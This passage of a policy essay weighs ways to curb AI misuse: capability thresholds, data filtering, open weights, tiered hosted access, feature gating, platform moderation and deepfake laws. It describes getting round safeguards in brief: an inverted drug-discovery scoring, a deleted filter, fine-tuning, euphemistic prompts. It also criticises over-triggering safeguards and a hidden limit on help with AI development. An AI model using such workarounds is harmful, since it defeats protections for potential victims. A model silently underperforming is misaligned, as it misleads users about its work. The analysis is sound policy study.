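Thresholds can also fail. Pilz and colleagues concede that a developer's tests may miss an ability that becomes apparent only after release, that spies may steal a model, and that companies' incentives may not favour caution. Some dangerous tools are also developed outside frontier laboratories. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* describes how two researchers in 2021 reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within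 hours. Making them would still have required chemicals and skill. A threshold for large general-purpose models would not have applied to the program.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a harmful skill by removing examples of it from the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for DALL-E 2, and Stability AI removed sexual images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, but an edit like that can't restore a skill the model never learned.

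Fine-tuning can restore a capability that data filtering removed, however, as it did for the video model Wan. Once one person shares the fine-tuned model, others can download it, so filtering an open model's training data delays misuse more than it prevents it. Filtering should work better where the missing knowledge is hard to replace. A working knowledge of virology would probably take far more material and expertise to restore than a face, which a model can learn from twenty photographs.

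The same property also disadvantages lawful users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease, and a company cannot restore that knowledge for an approved hospital by changing a setting.

### Publishing the weights

A developer cannot undo publication, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. But waiting also delays the benefits of open models, which Bernardi and colleagues list as faster innovation, more outside scrutiny and less concentration of power in a few companies.

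Investigators have traced far more harm to open image and video models than to open language models, so the evidence does not support one rule for every model. A safety gate matters most for requests that a hosted model would reliably refuse.

One developer's caution also achieves little if a rival publishes something similar. Bernardi and colleagues cite the French company Mistral, which released some weights without safeguards so that users could develop their own moderation. They expect such differences to multiply as more companies and countries produce capable models. A coordinated delay would work better, but competitors would have to agree to it, including those in the United States and China.

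### One model in two forms

A company that hosts a model can decide who may use it and for what. Requiring payment is a weak check on its own. Grok's paywall reportedly reduced the number of sexual images on X, but ElevenLabs' paywall did not stop a magician from cloning President Biden's voice for a dollar.

Anthropic tried a more selective approach on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If a Fable user asked about a restricted topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions keep this division, and organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes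 for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic had tuned the safeguards cautiously. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of those sessions were harmless. Silicon Canals reported that asking Fable 5 what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) triggered a switch to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users also lost some privacy because, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes, Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days.

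Anderljung and Hazell, who wrote *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose judging such a restriction by the misuse it prevents against the use it destroys:

trade-off = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A result above one means the restriction prevents more harm than benefit. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 95% of harmful sessions and 4% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it stops 950 harmful ones and 39,960 harmless ones. It triggers in 4.1% of sessions, in line with Anthropic's figure, yet about 98% of the sessions it stops are harmless. If stopping a session prevents all its harm or benefit, the filter is worthwhile only if the average harmful session does more than 42 times as much harm as the average harmless one does good.

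Sending requests to a weaker model improves this balance. If harmless users lose only a fifth of the benefit and harmful users still get nothing they can use, the required ratio falls from 42 to about 8. A hospital intrusion would easily exceed either figure, while one more spam email probably would not. All the inputs except the 5% are invented, and the hardest to estimate is the share of harmful sessions.

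Anderljung and Hazell add that a restriction often works best when few people know its details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when their locations aren't known. But a customer who doesn't know about a safeguard may take a deliberately limited answer for the model's best. Fable 5's users faced this risk because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with developing frontier language models without making this visible to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised and agreed to show the restriction.

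The US government then ordered a much blunter restriction, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It restored Fable 5 with an added classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding (Anthropic, 2026). The order shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, which would be impossible with published weights, but that lawful customers lose access at the same time as everyone else.

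Vetting can also fail if approved users share their accounts or criminals resell them. Attackers in Britain used illegally resold access to hosted models in autumn 2026, but the country's cyber agency did not mention Mythos. That could be because vetting worked or because criminals had easier options.

### Launching a feature to everyone

The owner of a popular product can restrict a feature without restricting the model behind it. OpenAI did this when it released Voice Engine without voice cloning, but X did not restrict Grok's editing button.

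Limiting what a feature can do is often more reliable than filtering requests. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but a user could get a violent picture by asking for a horse in a puddle of red liquid. An image editor that does not accept photographs of strangers does not have to infer what the user intends. This restriction also blocks harmless edits, so how much is lost depends on how many people wanted to make them.

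Before a full launch, a company can give a new button to a random 1% of accounts and compare their harmful requests with everyone else's while the model stays the same. This would test the effect of access far better than dates and press reports can. It would miss the effect of publicity, but it would delay lawful users by only a few weeks. The gate cannot stop people from going to another product, so it works best against abuse that depends on convenience.

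### Repositories, app stores and payment firms

Most people who misuse an open model need a site, an app or someone to teach them. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. Users on 4chan shared 156 LoRA files for depicting 141 female celebrities, while Reddit users posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps. The model that 4chan users mentioned most for this purpose came up 1,049 times there but only 18 times on Reddit.

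App stores and payment firms can therefore reach people who want a finished app, while model repositories can reach those who assemble their own tools. Medeiros and colleagues cite a policy on real people's likenesses at Civitai, a model-sharing site, as evidence that a host can act effectively. But they also saw users move files to temporary sharing services and private messaging apps. Users got around earlier removals from model repositories and app stores in similar ways.

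A host that removes every model of a real person also removes some that the person consented to or that served as satire. But it can relist a model it removed by mistake, and the rest of its collection stays available.

Skill remains an obstacle, so moderators can also target the people who teach it. Medeiros and colleagues linked people who write tutorials and answer questions to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator. The link may not be causal, since keen newcomers would seek out help anyway. The data are also limited, because only about 4% of the 4chan comments came from people who used a name. If the link is causal, removing a few guides and the people who write them could do more than deleting one model among thousands.

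### The Take It Down Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later the marketplace MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one and looked for an effect on three other forums.

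One was 4chan's *Adult Requests* board, where 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for sexual fakes. The other two were large pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. The researchers counted weekly posts from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025 and, on the two websites, weekly contributors who had posted nothing in the previous two months.

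To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they built a synthetic control for each section that contained fakes. This is a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site:

expected posts = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is the number of posts in one of the other sections that week. The weights *w* are never negative and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the mix followed the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

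Because a gap can also arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the events had affected it, then ranked all the sections by how much the fit worsened after April. If the section actually affected ranks first out of 27, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Weekly measure | Average gap from the expected level | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts in *Adult Requests* | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
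| Website A, posts of fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, new contributors of fakes | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, new contributors, "AI-generated" | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Activity was above the expected level in six of the seven series, and the one decline could easily be chance. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because with only ten boards to rank, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.100, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

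Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on any of the three forums. Website A apparently has no procedure for removal requests. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, so a request would usually come too late. Website B says it honours requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. The data end well before May 2026, the Act's deadline for platforms to set up removal procedures. The study therefore tests the effects of announcing a law and closing a site, but cannot show whether enforced takedowns work.

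The researchers also overstate their evidence when they write that the Act caused the increases. Website A began to outpace its control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a British deadline for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which distorted its figures just before the vote. More fundamentally, the controls consist mostly of ordinary pornography, which would not grow when AI tools improve. Better tools, such as the video model Wan 2.1, released that February, could therefore have caused some or all of the gaps.

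Migration from MrDeepfakes is unlikely to explain everything either. The site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while the gap on Website A alone was 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, but probably not more than five times as busy.

The study does show that any deterrent effect was too small to outweigh whatever was driving growth on these forums. It measured posts rather than views and left out the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so its data can't establish whether total activity across all sites rose. It also doesn't rule out an effect on companies. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai changed its rules in April 2025 because it expected closer scrutiny. But when its card processor withdrew the next month, Civitai turned to cryptocurrency.

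### The European ban on nudify tools

The EU has banned certain tools as well as their abusive use. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

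Under the ban, as described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider may not offer a system meant for this purpose. A provider also breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material.

These conditions place little burden on lawful users. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets developers build the underlying technical abilities and exempts medical images and virtual fitting rooms, among other uses. The ban also does not cover partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. It would therefore not have applied to many of Grok's bikini pictures, although Medeiros and colleagues count the Grok episode among the incidents that shaped such laws.

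Open models leave another gap. If a general image model produces sexual fakes only after fine-tuning, the second condition seems not to apply to its developer, because fine-tuning is a significant technical change. Whoever publishes the fine-tuned version is clearly liable but may be an anonymous user outside Europe.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A nudify service with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000 under this law, though criminal law may add to that. The threat is much more serious for a company like X.

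Enforcement has begun unevenly. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). The campaign group EDRi (2026) accepts that the harms are real but complains that legislators rushed the ban and that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits at home.

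It is too early to tell whether the ban works. Researchers could test it by comparing visits to nudify sites from EU countries with visits from similar countries outside the EU, before and after 2 December. A fall only in the EU would suggest that the ban works, if researchers could also show that users had not merely disguised their location.

### The case for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that gates on models can remain the main safeguard for long. They cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If regulators control every model above a fixed level of ability, the rule will eventually cover small companies and even individuals as costs fall. Raising the threshold as the most advanced models improve would keep the rule practical, but it would free older models from control even though their abilities are still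 dangerous.

They therefore recommend adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability without changing who has it. For attacks on power grids and hospitals, that could mean better intruder detection, AI-assisted defence, backup systems, and plans for rapid repair.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even more weight on resilience. They argue that limits on who can have a model are hard to enforce and concentrate power. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, whereas a mail filter can also check the sender and the links.

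The best evidence for gates in this position comes from spam filters. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by Microsoft and Google researchers that people would receive 300 times as much spam without investment in filters. The federal government also added tests to its comment site to keep out automated submissions, partly in response to a 2019 case in which a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on health insurance. Officials took the comments seriously until the student confessed.

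Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has proposed that some platforms use hash matching to find illegal intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Hash matching compares uploads with stored fingerprints of known images, so it can stop repeated uploads of the same picture but can't detect a new fake. Adaptation also shifts work to people who did not create the problem, such as the magazine editor who reads hundreds of suspected AI stories.

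Pilz and colleagues reply that some attacks may have no adequate defence. For example, a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Anderljung and Hazell also generally prefer later measures, because these can account for more of the circumstances. But they favour restricting a capability if later measures are inadequate, the possible harm is very large, or the restriction barely affects lawful use. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on models. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms are exceptions to the general preference for later measures. Biological attacks are the strongest candidate because a single success could kill so many people.

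### Matching the gate to the constraint

A gate reduces a harm only if it acts on the binding constraint, meaning the condition that currently limits the harm. One can find that constraint by asking what would happen if each condition for the harm became easier to meet. Making spam easier to write would now add little, since chatbots and open models already write it almost for free. Switching off mail filters would let far more of it through, so filters are the constraint and the place to invest. Many criminals would like to carry out attacks that need unknown software flaws, but few can, so access to the strongest models still matters for those attacks.

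| Harm | Binding constraint in late 2026 | Gate or defence that acts on it | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual fakes by casual users | Finding an easy tool | Feature launches, app stores, payment firms, the EU ban | Disguised apps and foreign operators |
| Sexual fakes by skilled users with their own hardware | Quality of open models | Data filters and the decision to publish weights | Fine-tuning and existing copies |
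| Distress calls with cloned voices | Probably finding and convincing victims | Checks by banks and families, with consent checks as a supplement | Victims who panic, services with weak checks |
| Spam | Mail filters | Better filters | Reworded messages |
| Deceptive election fakes | Demand and an audience | Platform rules and penalties for deception | Paid advertising |
| Attacks on known software flaws | Systems without repairs | Faster repairs | Old equipment |
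| Attacks on unknown software flaws | Access to the strongest models | Capability thresholds and vetted access | Theft, resold accounts, open models that catch up |
| Biological attack by a novice | Materials and laboratory skill | Screening of DNA orders and laboratory controls | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Biological attack by a trained scientist | Possibly specialised knowledge | Capability thresholds, vetted access, data filters | Small specialised models |
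| Damage by AI agents | Permissions and human checks | Limits on what an agent can change | Users who grant full access |

The rows on voice cloning and trained scientists are the least certain, because nobody has good counts of voice cloning or trials with trained scientists. The row on unknown flaws is likely to change soonest. Once someone publishes an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, vetting will no longer keep that ability scarce, and defenders will have to rely on finding and repairing the flaws first.
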